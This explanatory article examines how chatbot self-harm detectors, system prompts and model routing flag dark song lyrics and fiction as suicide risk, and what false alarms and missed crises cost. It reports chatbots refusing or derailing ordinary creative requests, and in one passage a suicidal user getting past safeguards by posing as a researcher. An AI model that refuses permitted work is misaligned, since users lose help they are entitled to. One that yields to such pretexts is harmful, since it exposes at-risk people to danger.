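# When chatbots mistake dark creative writing for a suicide risk: how self-harm detection is tuned and what false alarms cost users

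## What does it mean for a chatbot to mistake a song for a crisis?

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude check conversations for signs that a user may be thinking about suicide or self-harm, because some people tell chatbots that they want to die. When a check finds such signs, the chatbot may give a helpline number, change its tone, switch to a more cautious model, or refuse the request. Lyrics, poems and stories can also trigger these checks when their writers are in no danger.

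Take an invented case. A songwriter pastes four lines into a chatbot and asks for help with the second verse:

> Pull the blind and let it snow,  
> tell the morning not to call.  
> I was tired a year ago,  
> I don't want to wake at all.

The chatbot tells her how sorry it is that she is in so much pain, gives her the number of a suicide helpline and pleads with her to stay safe. She is fine and was just stuck for a rhyme, but the reply doesn't include a verse.

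Suppose a second user, a man, pastes the same four lines with the same request, but means every word. If the chatbot simply writes eight more bars about snow, it fails him far more seriously than it failed the songwriter. Any change that spares her should also be judged by its effect on him.

Both users may be dealing with a classifier, a model that reads text and scores or labels it, here for signs of suicide or self-harm. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes one for software developers that returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of several categories, where a higher score means higher confidence. A score above a set threshold triggers a response. If the lyric scores 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, both users get the helpline, and the songwriter is a false positive, or false alarm, because the system treats someone as at risk who is not. If the threshold is 0.7, both get a verse, and the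 man is a false negative, or missed case.

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true risk cases that the system flags. If 100 people at risk write to a chatbot and it flags 90, its sensitivity is 90%. Specificity is the share of safe cases that the system leaves unflagged. If it leaves 950 out of 1,000 safe cases unflagged, its specificity is 95%. Lowering the threshold for flagging can only add flags, so sensitivity rises or stays the same, while specificity falls or stays the same.

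The number of false alarms also depends on the base rate, which is how common true risk cases are among everything the system checks. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's own life, from passing thoughts to a plan. Because these cases are so rare, OpenAI wrote, useful recall means having to "tolerate some false positives".

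The helpline number the chatbot gave the songwriter is what companies call a crisis resource, a term that also covers crisis chat links and similar ways to reach human help.

### A wrong guess and a wrong reply

Two different errors could produce the reply the songwriter got, though she would probably describe only one, that the chatbot thought she was suicidal. In the first, the detection is wrong. The classifier gives her lyric 0.95, and the system infers a risk that is absent. In the second, the score is borderline but the reply treats the risk as certain. The lyric scores 0.51, just over the threshold, which triggers a fixed message about how much pain she is in. A friend who was half sure would have asked.

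OpenAI tells developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision". Developers therefore choose how a chatbot responds to a score of 0.51, and a better classifier will not fix a badly chosen response.

Users see only the chatbot's reply, so their complaints tend to combine errors in detection with errors in response. In one example, a post on OpenAI's forum titled *Safety Hotline Messages Triggering Harm Instead of Preventing It*, a user objects to helpline prompts that appear on plainly autobiographical text. The user's suggested fixes include distinguishing autobiography from an active crisis, which is a matter of detection, and using softer responses before inserting phone numbers, which would leave the detector unchanged.

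*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence that the two errors can occur separately. It tested eight language models on social media posts that did disclose suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Depending on the condition, a model saw the post alone, with a label describing what it contained, with a response protocol that the researchers had developed with clinicians, or with both the label and the protocol. A separate model, which was not told the condition, checked every reply for 29 possible faults, such as inattention to the person's distress or inaccurate information.

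The label, which told models what they were reading, helped little, even though it should have removed most of the detection problem. On posts from r/SuicideWatch, a peer-support community on Reddit, it made four of the eight models worse and none significantly better. Llama-3.1-8B's share of replies with at least one fault rose from 55.5% to 71.8%, even as its rate of refusing to engage fell from 12.9% to 1.2%. The protocol, which told models how to answer and was used without the label, significantly reduced faulty replies in 22 of 24 pairings of model and dataset.

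When Goel and colleagues told Gemma-3-27B that posts from X contained self-harm, the share of its replies with inaccurate information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. Across the models that showed this shift, the inaccuracies included irrelevant support resources and inappropriate advice to escalate. A false positive gives a song the same label by mistake, so it might lead to similar errors. An AI judge scored the replies, and the study used social-media posts, so any lesson for songwriters is an inference.

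The reply can also fail when the user really is in distress. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to resources. A chatbot could correctly detect distress in the man with the four lines and still not give him a number to call.

It also isn't always obvious which replies are wrong. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether replies in mental-health conversations were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

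### What should the alarm find?

Whether a flag is a false alarm depends on what the classifier is meant to detect. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide, the classifier gives a frame from a war film a score of 0.86 for violence and flags it. The flag is correct even though nobody was hurt, because the category covers content that depicts death, violence or injury.

OpenAI has three categories for self-harm and suicide, one of which covers instructions. Of the other two, "self-harm" covers content that promotes, encourages or depicts acts of self-harm, including suicide. A chapter in which a character kills himself belongs there, whoever wrote it. "Self-harm/intent" covers content in which "the speaker" expresses that they are harming themselves or intend to. In a song, "the speaker" could be the voice in the lyrics or the woman who typed them, and the definition does not specify which.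 Her verse may fit neither category on a strict reading, since it expresses a wish and describes no act, but a classifier could easily flag it anyway.

Clinicians screen for suicide risk by asking people about their own thoughts. The first question in Columbia University's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2026), a widely used screening questionnaire, includes whether in the past month you have "wished you could go to sleep and not wake up". The songwriter's last line is nearly the same. In an older version, the Research Foundation for Mental Hygiene's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2008), a yes means that the person "endorses" the thought. The songwriter put the thought into a rhyming lyric, but if asked whether it was her own, she would say no. A clinician could take that answer into account, but a classifier that reads only the lyric doesn't have it.

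The same flag, or the same silence, can therefore be right under one target and wrong under the other:

| What the chatbot receives | Target: text about suicide | Target: a person at risk |
|---|---|---|
| A novelist's chapter on a character's suicide; the novelist is well | A flag is correct | A flag is a false positive |
| The four-line lyric, read as being about suicide; the writer is well | A flag is correct | A flag is a false positive |
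| The same lyric; the writer is at risk | A flag is correct | A flag is correct |
| An everyday question with no mention of death; the writer is at risk | Silence is correct | Silence is a false negative |

The case in the last row is realistic. OpenAI noted in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that a request can look ordinary by itself but mean something very different after earlier signs of distress.

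A wide target is easy to confuse with a low threshold because both produce many flags. Anthropic has chosen a wide target, at least in part, because its classifier for Claude flags fictional scenarios centred on suicide as well as possible suicidal ideation. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) describes a detector for social-media posts that has something closer to a low threshold. One of its components is a language model prompted to look for suicidal intent and to "default to suicide" for anything ambiguous. The target is still a person who may be suicidal, but the designers have accepted that this component will often be wrong.

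Published error rates depend on whether a system's designers count flagging fiction as a correct detection. Two systems could interrupt exactly the same songwriters, and the one whose designers count it as correct would report fewer false positives. Test scores have a similar limit. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives its moderation model 0.841 for "self-harm" and 0.826 for "self-harm/intent" on area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. This measure summarizes, across all thresholds, how many true cases the model catches and what share of its flags are correct (precision, or positive predictive value). A flag counts as correct if it matches the label on a sample of public text, regardless of how the writer was doing. OpenAI's base rates are also hard to interpret, because they count conversations and messages with certain indicators,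 and the company does not say whether a lyric can count as an indicator.

Lawmakers have not settled what chatbots should detect either. California's companion-chatbot law, as reproduced on LegiScan's *CA SB243* page, calls for a referral to crisis services "if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm". A cautious lawyer would say that a songwriter might be expressing suicidal ideation when her narrator does. *The Rest of the West*, the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the California, Oregon and Washington laws, warns that operators may struggle to determine when the duty to intervene begins.

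### The writing at issue

Several kinds of creative material can set off these alarms, and they differ mostly in whom "I" refers to. In an original lyric or poem, it may be the writer, an invented voice, or a mix of both. In a quoted lyric, the words are someone else's, though people may quote a song because it describes how they feel. In fiction, any "I" is a character. Roleplay is harder to recognize because the user speaks as the character, in the present tense, to a chatbot that replies in character, and a single message may contain nothing that shows it is roleplay.

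Memoir is the exception, because the "I" really is the author and the despair really happened. It differs from a crisis because the despair is in the past. Columbia University's screener accounts for timing. Its questions about suicidal thoughts cover the past month, and its question about suicidal behaviour covers first the person's lifetime and then the past three months. An author describing a bad winter twenty years ago could truthfully answer no to the questions about thoughts. A classifier that sees only one vivid paragraph may have no date to show that the despair is past.

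### Why the safeguards tightened from 2025

The failures that drew public attention in 2025 were crises that chatbots missed. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, published that August, referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" of people who had used ChatGPT during acute crises. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* reports that the family of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued the company. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken over long conversations and that some content had got past its blocks, usually because a classifier had underestimated its severity. The company said it was tuning its blocking thresholds "so protections trigger when they should".

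Those are corrections for false negatives. Unless the classifier itself improves, adjusting its threshold to catch more of these missed cases will also flag more songwriters. By October 2025 OpenAI had also updated ChatGPT's default model and was rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. In OpenAI's automated grading of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, 91% of the new model's replies matched the behaviour the company wanted, up from 77%.

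State legislators pushed in the same direction. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* counted 98 chatbot bills across 34 states in the 2026 sessions and linked the concern behind them partly to well-known incidents involving self-harm. Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026) reports that twelve states had passed companion-chatbot laws by September. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Much of the debate has been about children, but the rules on expressions of self-harm typically apply to all users, according to Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026), so they would also cover adult novelists. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that general-purpose chatbots may fall under California's and Washington's definitions, which depend on what a system can do.

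The legal pressure favors a low threshold for flagging suicide risk. California and Oregon let individuals sue for $1,000 per violation. An operator could face such a claim if it fails to refer a user who has expressed suicidal ideation, but showing a helpline number unnecessarily doesn't violate California's referral clause.

In May 2026, OpenAI described training ChatGPT to connect warning signs within and across conversations "without overreacting in ordinary conversations". It reported a 50% improvement in safe responses in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. It also tested whether the notes that carry safety context between conversations made everyday chats worse, and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. It gave no separate result for lyrics or fiction.

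## How do chatbots detect self-harm risk, and what does a detection set off?

Several layers of software shape the response to the songwriter's message. A separate classifier may score the message. The chat model that writes the reply has its own training in how to handle dark subjects, and it is also given a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company places before every conversation. Some chatbots also draw on earlier messages, including ones from other conversations. The layers can produce conflicting results, so she might get a good second verse with a helpline banner above it.

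Some companies disclose more about these layers than others. According to a California Assembly bill analysis, the state requires operators of companion chatbots to publish details of their self-harm protocol, but a protocol can contain little about engineering. Anthropic has published a good deal about Claude, so this section starts with what happens when she sends her message to Claude.

### The separate classifier

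On Claude.ai, a small AI model scans active conversations for moments when a user might need support. When it flags one, the site displays a banner with ways to reach a helpline. The banner comes from "a separate detection system", not from Claude, according to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*.

Under Anthropic's written protocol for suicide and self-harm, that system should catch users who may be expressing such thoughts themselves, users who ask how to help someone else in distress, and fiction "with significant themes of suicide or self-harm". So when the banner appears beside a novelist's chapter about a character's suicide, the system is working as designed. The songwriter's case is less clear, because the banner is meant for fiction or other media that "generally centers on" those themes, and four lines about snow and not waking may or may not meet that description.

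Anthropic has limited how much an unneeded banner affects users. They can dismiss it for about two hours, and neither using nor ignoring it affects their account. The helplines match the user's location and come from ThroughLine, which maintains a worldwide directory of verified services. The banner may also offer a safety plan, a short personal guide to getting through suicidal moments, which users make on the nonprofit Koko's website. Neither organization sees the conversation. Anthropic writes that it would "rather offer support when it's not needed" than miss someone who could use it.

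Because of the two-hour pause, the songwriter doesn't see a banner on every draft, but the man who means the same lines could miss one he needs. Suppose he asks a question about a film, which triggers a banner, and he dismisses it. If he types the lyric an hour later, no second banner appears, and only Claude's reply can point him to help.

Ash, a mental-health app from the company Slingshot AI, also keeps its detector separate from its chat model, but it screens messages in two stages. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the company, describe the process in *Beyond Simulations*. A fast filter first turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The developers tuned this filter for high recall, so it misses few real risks but raises many alarms. A slower language model then checks the flagged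 messages to filter out false alarms. If it confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources, and Ash enters a "risk mitigation mode" that puts its replies under closer safety monitoring for up to five turns or until the session ends.

Ash's detector reads only what the user types, not the chat model's replies or internal workings, and it alone controls the banner. As a result, someone who mentions a suicidal period from years ago may see a banner while Ash continues the conversation without switching to a crisis script, which is close to ideal for a memoirist.

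*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes another two-step filter, built by the health-technology company Verily. A prompted language model first decides whether a message shows a crisis. If the model finds one, the filter labels its type, such as suicide, self-harm, psychosis, abuse or an eating disorder, to help a service choose suitable resources. Unlike Ash's second step, this one does not recheck the alarm, so a lyric wrongly flagged in the first step would stay flagged and be labelled as a type of crisis.

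Verily's filter was also tested on single, simulated messages. The safe ones were about topics such as appointments, insurance and lab results, so the results are little help in predicting how it would treat a song.

The simplest detectors look for particular words. Futurism reported that in 2024 the companion app Character.AI told users it had added a pop-up "triggered when the user inputs certain phrases" about self-harm or suicide. The songwriter's verse contains neither of those words, so a phrase list built around them would not flag her, but it would also miss the man.

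### The chat model's own training

The chat model may recognize a risk even if no classifier fires. Anthropic trains Claude for this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred answers. It decides which answers are preferred based partly on people's feedback and partly on its own view of the character Claude should have, and in-house experts advise on sensitive conversations. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental-health experts on the October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that this work led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's desired behaviour.

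The chat model has a large advantage over a classifier because it can ask the user questions. In September 2026, Anthropic published test results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same underlying model. Its policy experts found the model more likely than its predecessor to ask users directly whether they were having suicidal thoughts. If asked, the songwriter could say no and continue her verse, while the man might say yes.

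A chat model can also pick up meanings that a detector misses. One Ash user had set up a private code, with symbols for self-harm and suicidal thoughts and colours for how close the user was to acting. Later messages used only the code. Ash's classifier did not flag them because they did not explicitly mention suicide or self-harm, but the chat model recognized the code and offered crisis resources. When Stamatis and colleagues audited real conversations, they confirmed 80 risk cases that the classifier had missed, and the chat model had offered crisis resources in 77 of them.

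The same sensitivity to context can mislead a model. Anthropic's reviewers found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more susceptible than its predecessor to framings that make a harmful request look legitimate, and they had earlier seen a similar weakness for fiction and roleplay in Claude Opus 5. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) cites an essay by the writer Django Ellenhorn, who got past a chatbot's safeguards while suicidal by saying he was a student doing research. The kind of context that helps a model respond appropriately to the songwriter could also lead it to miss the risk to someone like Ellenhorn.

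### The system prompt

Training gives a model general habits, and the system prompt adjusts them for a particular product. According to *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic was the only major AI lab that published the system prompts for its chat products as of April 2026. Outsiders can therefore read only Claude's line by line.

Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) has a long passage on users' wellbeing, and its rules support different responses to a dark lyric. Claude should avoid making claims about anyone's mental state, including the user's, which would rule out telling the songwriter how much pain she is in. But in ambiguous cases, Claude should try to "ensure the person is happy" and approaching things in a healthy way, which gives it a reason to check how she is. Elsewhere in the prompt, Anthropic advises that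 shorter replies are safer if a conversation "feels risky or off".

Anthropic tells Claude to answer factual or research questions about suicide, then note at the end that the topic is sensitive and offer to help find support, without listing services unless the user asks. If someone mentions distress and also wants information that could help them hurt themselves, Claude should withhold it and respond to the distress. The wellbeing passage has no rule for songs or stories about suicide, so Claude must decide whether the songwriter's request is one of the ambiguous cases or just a request for a verse.

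A different part of the prompt covers lyrics for an unrelated reason. Claude must not reproduce existing songs, even when a user pastes in someone else's lines one at a time and describes them "as their own song". If Claude mistook an original lyric for a published one, it might refuse the request, and the writer might blame the suicide safeguards. Anyone who counts false alarms from user complaints would have to separate these refusals from the ones the safeguards caused.

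In Anthropic's simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of cases without a system prompt and in 94% with the one from Claude.ai. The samples were small, with margins of error of 14 and 7 percentage points, but the 34-point gap is much larger. The model also refused slightly more harmless single requests on the same subject, rising from none without the prompt to 0.45%, or about one in 220, on Claude.ai. That figure may not apply to songwriters, because when Anthropic explained its tests in 2025, it put fiction in a separate group of ambiguous requests.

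The prompt and the banner are part of Claude.ai, and a songwriting app built on the same model does not automatically have either. Anthropic encourages developers to add comparable safeguards. The songwriter could therefore see a banner on Claude.ai but not in the app, even though both use the same Claude model.

It is also unclear whether Claude receives any signal when the suicide classifier fires. Anthropic can attach reminders to a user's message when "a classifier fires", and its September prompt names six kinds, none of which refers to self-harm by name, although a general one such as "ethics_reminder" might cover it. If no signal reaches the model, the banner and Claude's reply are based on separate assessments of the user's risk.

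### Earlier messages and earlier conversations

A lyric is easier to interpret alongside the user's earlier messages. Half an hour of talk about rhyme schemes suggests a songwriter at work, while a message about giving away a guitar and saying goodbye to friends suggests a risk of suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz distinguish systems by how much context they use: one message, a whole conversation, several conversations, or information about the account and beyond. Every company they examined could check a single message, but long conversations were harder to check.

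OpenAI's safety summaries, announced in May 2026, are meant to carry warning signs from one conversation to another. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short, factual note about earlier messages that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. ChatGPT keeps the note for a limited time and uses it only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. ChatGPT may then try to de-escalate, withhold dangerous details or steer the user toward something safer. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a note, how much history to include and how long to use it. The notes are separate from the general memory that personalizes ChatGPT's replies.

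Suppose the man told ChatGPT on Monday that he had a plan to die, then pasted the lyric into a new chat on Wednesday. Without such a note, Wednesday's message would look just like the songwriter's. In OpenAI's tests on suicide and self-harm cases that ran across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time.

A summary could present the narrator's feelings as the songwriter's own. "User said she does not want to wake up" would match what she typed but misrepresent what she meant, and it could make ChatGPT more cautious about her next song too. OpenAI scored its summaries at 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality, across more than 4,000 evaluations. It does not say whether the errors included fiction recorded as fact.

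Anthropic is more restrictive with Claude's ordinary memory. Since August 2026, it has left out topics such as health unless the user chooses to include them, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). This should make a poem from last month less likely to affect a conversation today, though a real disclosure is also less likely to carry over.

### Switching to another model

A detection can also change which model answers. OpenAI began testing what it called a safety routing system in ChatGPT in September 2025. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system may switch models when a conversation touches on "sensitive and emotional topics". The message then goes to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such topics. The system chooses separately for each message, and the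 switch is temporary. ChatGPT names the active model if the user asks.

The songwriter might discuss the title with her usual model, get her second verse from a more cautious one, and return to the first when she asks for a rhyme for "snow". Nothing on the screen would tell her that the model had changed. The Decoder reported that users had identified a variant called "gpt-5-chat-safety", and that one user's technical review found harmless emotional or personal prompts being sent to it. Several users said they felt patronized. The review is only one person's testing, but Heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* also noted that nobody outside OpenAI could tell how sensitive a topic had to be to trigger the switch.

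In October 2025 OpenAI began sending the sensitive parts of conversations to a different model, GPT-5 Instant, which it had updated to respond faster and more supportively, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Routes Sensitive Chats to GPT-5 Instant for More Supportive Responses*. OpenAI retired that model from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its release notes (OpenAI, 2026). Its May 2026 post on sensitive conversations describes better training and safety summaries but does not mention routing. Descriptions from 2025 therefore explain how safety routing works, but they are poor evidence of which model, if any, now takes over when a user writes a dark lyric.

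Anthropic also reroutes some requests from its Fable models to Claude Opus 5. It gives cybersecurity as an example, where misuse could cause serious damage, and does not link the rerouting to self-harm in its published explanation.

### What other companies disclose

Google describes how Gemini responds to risk more fully than how it detects it. *An update on our mental health work* (Bell and Richardson, April 2026) announced two levels of response. If a conversation suggests that a user may need information about mental health, Gemini shows a panel headed "Help is available". If it suggests a possible suicide or self-harm crisis, Gemini shows a simpler "one-touch" panel for calling, texting or chatting with a hotline. The option to contact the hotline stays visible for the rest of the conversation. The songwriter would therefore see it beside every remaining draft, whereas Claude's banner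 would stay hidden for two hours. The option would also still be there if the man changed his mind an hour later.

Google does not explain in that announcement what signals separate the two levels or how Gemini treats fiction. The permanent panel may be a change from an earlier policy. In February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz reported that when Gemini detected a high probability of self-harm or suicide, it would redirect the user to crisis resources without continuing the conversation.

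Developers who build on Meta's Llama models can choose to use the suicide and self-harm category in its classifier, Llama Guard, to block replies that "enable, encourage, or endorse" self-harm. The category applies to what the chatbot writes, so it could allow a sad verse that doesn't encourage self-harm, or a cheerful answer to someone in danger.

Character.AI has moved beyond its 2024 pop-up and now works with ThroughLine and Koko, a spokesperson told Crisis Now. The interviewer, who tested the app, needed several clicks to reach the resources. CHAI, another companion app, intervenes more forcefully. Its *Urgent Help and Support Services* describes a system that scans every user message for self-harm content and, when it finds some, either generates no reply or substitutes a safer one. Users who express self-harm intent also get a notice about crisis services. Saltz and Leibowicz found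 reports that xAI's Grok gave crisis resources inconsistently, and they found no public DeepSeek policy on users' self-harm language.

### From a banner to a refusal

The responses these systems can give within the chat differ in how much of the user's request survives and how strongly they imply that something is wrong with her. On those two measures, they run roughly from least to most intrusive as follows:

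| Response | What the songwriter gets | What the man gets |
|---|---|---|
| Banner | Her verse, beside a helpline link | A verse, and a link he may ignore |
| Brief check-in | Her verse, with a short message or question about how she is | An opening to say that the words are his own |
| Change of tone | A gentler or more guarded reply, perhaps with a weaker verse | A reply to his distress, if the model recognizes it |
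| Change of model | A reply from a model she did not choose | A reply from a model meant to take more care |
| Refusal | No verse | No verse, and perhaps a helpline number |

ChatGPT's check-in can look much like a banner. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* describes a small message, such as "Just checking in", that makes it easier to reach a helpline. Text the user types or a page she opens in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, can trigger the message, so the songwriter might see one just by reading someone else's lyrics. A question from the chat model itself takes more effort to deal with, because she has to answer it or ignore it.

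A change of tone can be as mild as adding a kind sentence to the verse the user asked for. The model may also drop the song and offer grounding, a set of exercises that direct attention to the present. When Saltz and Leibowicz tested ChatGPT with a question about self-harm in February 2026, the reply included a grounding exercise that asks the user to name five things they can see, four they can feel, and so on. This may help someone with a strong urge to hurt themselves, but it would confuse a songwriter who had asked for a verse.

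Ranking a change of model above a change of tone is debatable. If the second model writes an equally good verse, the songwriter may never notice. But the switch can alter the style, quality and caution of the whole reply, and she has no obvious way to object to a change she can't see.

Chatbots also combine responses. In the same February test, ChatGPT declined only to describe ways of self-harm. It also asked whether the user was safe, suggested coping exercises and displayed a "Help is available" panel. A chatbot could likewise refuse to give a songwriter details of a method but still finish her chorus, which is far less intrusive than refusing to help with the song at all.

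A complete refusal is the worst response for the songwriter, and it may not protect the man. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a conversation can harm someone in crisis by abandoning them. They cite research by Judd and colleagues (2025) in which OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, became less likely to invite further conversation as users gave more signs of suicide risk.

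## Why do lyrics, poems and fiction look like distress to a detector?

The songwriter's last line, "I don't want to wake at all", is close to "asleep and never wake", a phrase that researchers once used to find suicidal people on Twitter. For *Multi-class machine classification of suicide-related communication on Twitter* (2017), Burnap, Colombo and colleagues gathered posts from suicide forums and Tumblr, asked crowdworkers whether each writer was suicidal, and picked out the terms more frequent in the posts judged suicidal. Two suicide researchers then cut the list to 62 words and phrases, including that one and "kill myself".

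A phrase gets onto a detector's list of warning signs because people in despair use it. Songwriters use the same phrases to make despair sound real, so the more convincing a dark lyric is, the more it resembles the posts researchers use to build detectors.

### What in the words misleads

The most basic clue is the word "I". Burnap and colleagues had their software count first-person pronouns because earlier research had found references to the self in suicidal writing. That clue is unreliable in a song, where the "I" may be invented. A novelist can mark a character's speech with quotation marks and "said Mara", but a lyricist rarely has room to do so.

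The tenses also make the song look more like distress. In a diary, "I was tired a year ago" followed by "I don't want to wake" would describe a low mood that has lasted a year and is getting worse, but the songwriter may have mentioned the year only to rhyme "ago" with "snow".

A crude filter finds only weather and a window blind in the imagery of the first two lines. A capable language model can recognize that snow, a darkened room and a morning that must not call all suggest withdrawal or death, so it may well score the verse higher. But understanding a metaphor doesn't reveal whose feelings it describes, so a model could get much better at reading poetry without getting any better at telling the songwriter from the man.

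The second line also sounds like a goodbye. Farewells can be a warning sign, but breakup songs and deathbed scenes often contain them too.

Lyrics also leave out much of the detail that would help a detector tell them from a personal account of distress. Someone describing their own bad week often mentions a job, a name or a reason. Songwriters tend to cut such details so that listeners can fit the song to their own lives, so the lyrics express a mood without showing what caused it or who feels it.

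### What the surrounding messages add

The rest of the conversation may show that the verse is creative writing. If the songwriter types "fix the rhyme in the last line" above her lyric, she is treating the line as something she can change, which people rarely do with a statement of how they feel. If she heads the verse "Mara, end of Act Two", the "I" is a character rather than the songwriter. Earlier drafts can be even stronger evidence. If yesterday's version ended "I don't want to dance at all", she has been trying out verbs, and may have chosen "wake" because it goes with "morning".

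None of this proves that she is safe. The man could ask for the same rhyme, call his character Mara and work through five drafts. But such details change the odds that a writer is at risk, and a system can use them only if it receives them. She might send her request with the first draft, then paste the second with only the word "Better?" A filter that scores one message at a time would then score four bleak lines and an ambiguous question without the earlier request.

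Even with some context, a detector can wrongly label a message as suicidal. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users whose experience with chatbots had been psychologically harmful. A language model labelled each message after reading it and the three before it. For labels that concerned harm, the researchers counted only scores of 9 or 10 out of 10. Two of them then read all 81 messages that the model had labelled as suicidal thoughts and confirmed 69, so about one in seven labels was wrong.

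Moore and colleagues revised their instructions many times to make the model separate roleplay from what users really meant. Some of those instructions would help a songwriter avoid a false alarm. Several labels exclude documents that the user includes but addresses to someone else, such as an email, and the label for delusional thinking excludes figurative, narrative and joking use. A chatbot company could give its own classifier similar instructions, but the classifier might then overlook the man's verse because it treats it as a document.

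### How social-media studies handled jokes, metaphors and fiction

Much of the research on detecting suicidal language uses social-media posts, and little of it has an obvious category for song lyrics. *Suicidal Ideation Detection on Social Media* (2022), a review, found that most studies labeled their data only as suicidal or non-suicidal.

Burnap and colleagues used seven categories for tweets: possible suicidal intent, campaigning, flippant references, information or support, memorials, news reports and "none of the above". Lyrics and fiction had no category of their own. At least four crowdworkers labelled each of 1,000 tweets, and the researchers threw out those on which fewer than three in four agreed. Of the 816 left, 30% were flippant and 13% showed possible suicidal intent.

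The best classifier labelled 90 of these tweets as suicidal, and 32 of those labels were wrong. Of those 32 tweets, 20 belonged in "none of the above", 11 were flippant and one was a memorial. The classifier also missed 20 of the 78 tweets that people had judged suicidal, and labelled 15 of those flippant. Discarding the disputed tweets probably made the task easier than it would be in real use. When the team later sampled 2,000 more tweets, three out of four annotators agreed on only 1,121 of them.

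Those error rates are out of date. The classifier was trained on tweets from 2014, which were at most 140 characters long, and it relied on word counts and hand-written patterns. A current language model can use far more information. But the classifier both mistook harmless writing for distress and missed real distress, and current models still make both kinds of error.

Researchers differ on how to treat even a phrase as plain as "I want to die". *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of Suicide Ideation Detection using Deep Learning* (2022) reused an older scheme that gives the phrase as an example of a "strongly concerning" tweet. *A machine learning approach predicts future risk to suicidal ideation* left it out of its search terms because people so often use it to express embarrassment.

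The older scheme also shows why a serious song is harder to classify than a joke. It gives less weight to tweets that are flippant or that make suicide conditional on some event, as in "If this happens, I will kill myself". A joke's flippancy is often obvious, but the last line of the songwriter's verse is earnest and unconditional, which the scheme rates as most worrying.

Some of the disagreement is over how annotators should label a post when they can't tell whether the writer is serious. *Detecting potentially harmful and protective suicide-related content on twitter* (2021) assigns jokes, suspected irony, exaggeration and metaphors such as "career suicide" to an off-topic category, along with any thought whose authenticity is "really unclear". It lists a comment about a film as an example of a different category. Treating unclear posts as off-topic would probably spare the songwriter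 a false alarm, but it could just as easily put the man's verse in the off-topic category.

Newer filters still have trouble with figurative material. In *FigSIM*, Chen, Carrotte and colleagues (2026) ran three moderation models on 1,049 memes from a Reddit community for suicide memes. Annotators had rated each meme on a scale based on Columbia University's screener. The models flagged between 14% and 30% of the memes rated as having no suicidal severity. At the next level, "wish to be dead", where the songwriter's last line would probably belong, they flagged 24% to 31%. Microsoft's Azure filter flagged slightly fewer memes at that level than at the lowest one.

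Some flags on the lowest-rated memes may be correct if the filters are meant to catch content about suicide, and the ratings describe the memes, not the people who posted them. Still, the filters barely distinguished memes that expressed a wish to be dead from memes that didn't. Figurative language could also hide severity, because Azure tended to give figurative memes lower scores than literal ones at the same severity level. A metaphor that keeps a filter from flagging a songwriter may also keep it from flagging someone at risk.

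People also find this hard. On a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, Chen and colleagues' annotators reached 0.65 when rating severity but only 0.56 when judging whether a meme was metaphorical, ironic or a pun.

### A field for metaphor

One response is to check for metaphor explicitly, as the 2025 detector in *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* does. In the first stage, BERT, a small and fast language model, classifies the short posts it can label with confidence. Long or uncertain posts go to a second stage, which the researchers built in two versions.

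In one version, a large language model records whether the post shows suicidal intent, how severe the distress is, whether the writer mentions a plan, whether the language is metaphorical or exaggerated, and whether the writer says goodbye. It also gives a short rationale. Software turns the answers into numbers. For example, "is_metaphor" becomes 1 for yes and 0 for no. Simpler classifiers trained on Reddit posts use these numbers to make a prediction, which the system combines with BERT's.

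The songwriter's verse and the man's would presumably both get a 1 for metaphor because the text is identical, and the form has no field for who is speaking. The prompt's example for the metaphor field is a student exaggerating about homework, where figurative language means the threat isn't real. But a writer can use a metaphor in a poem and still be serious.

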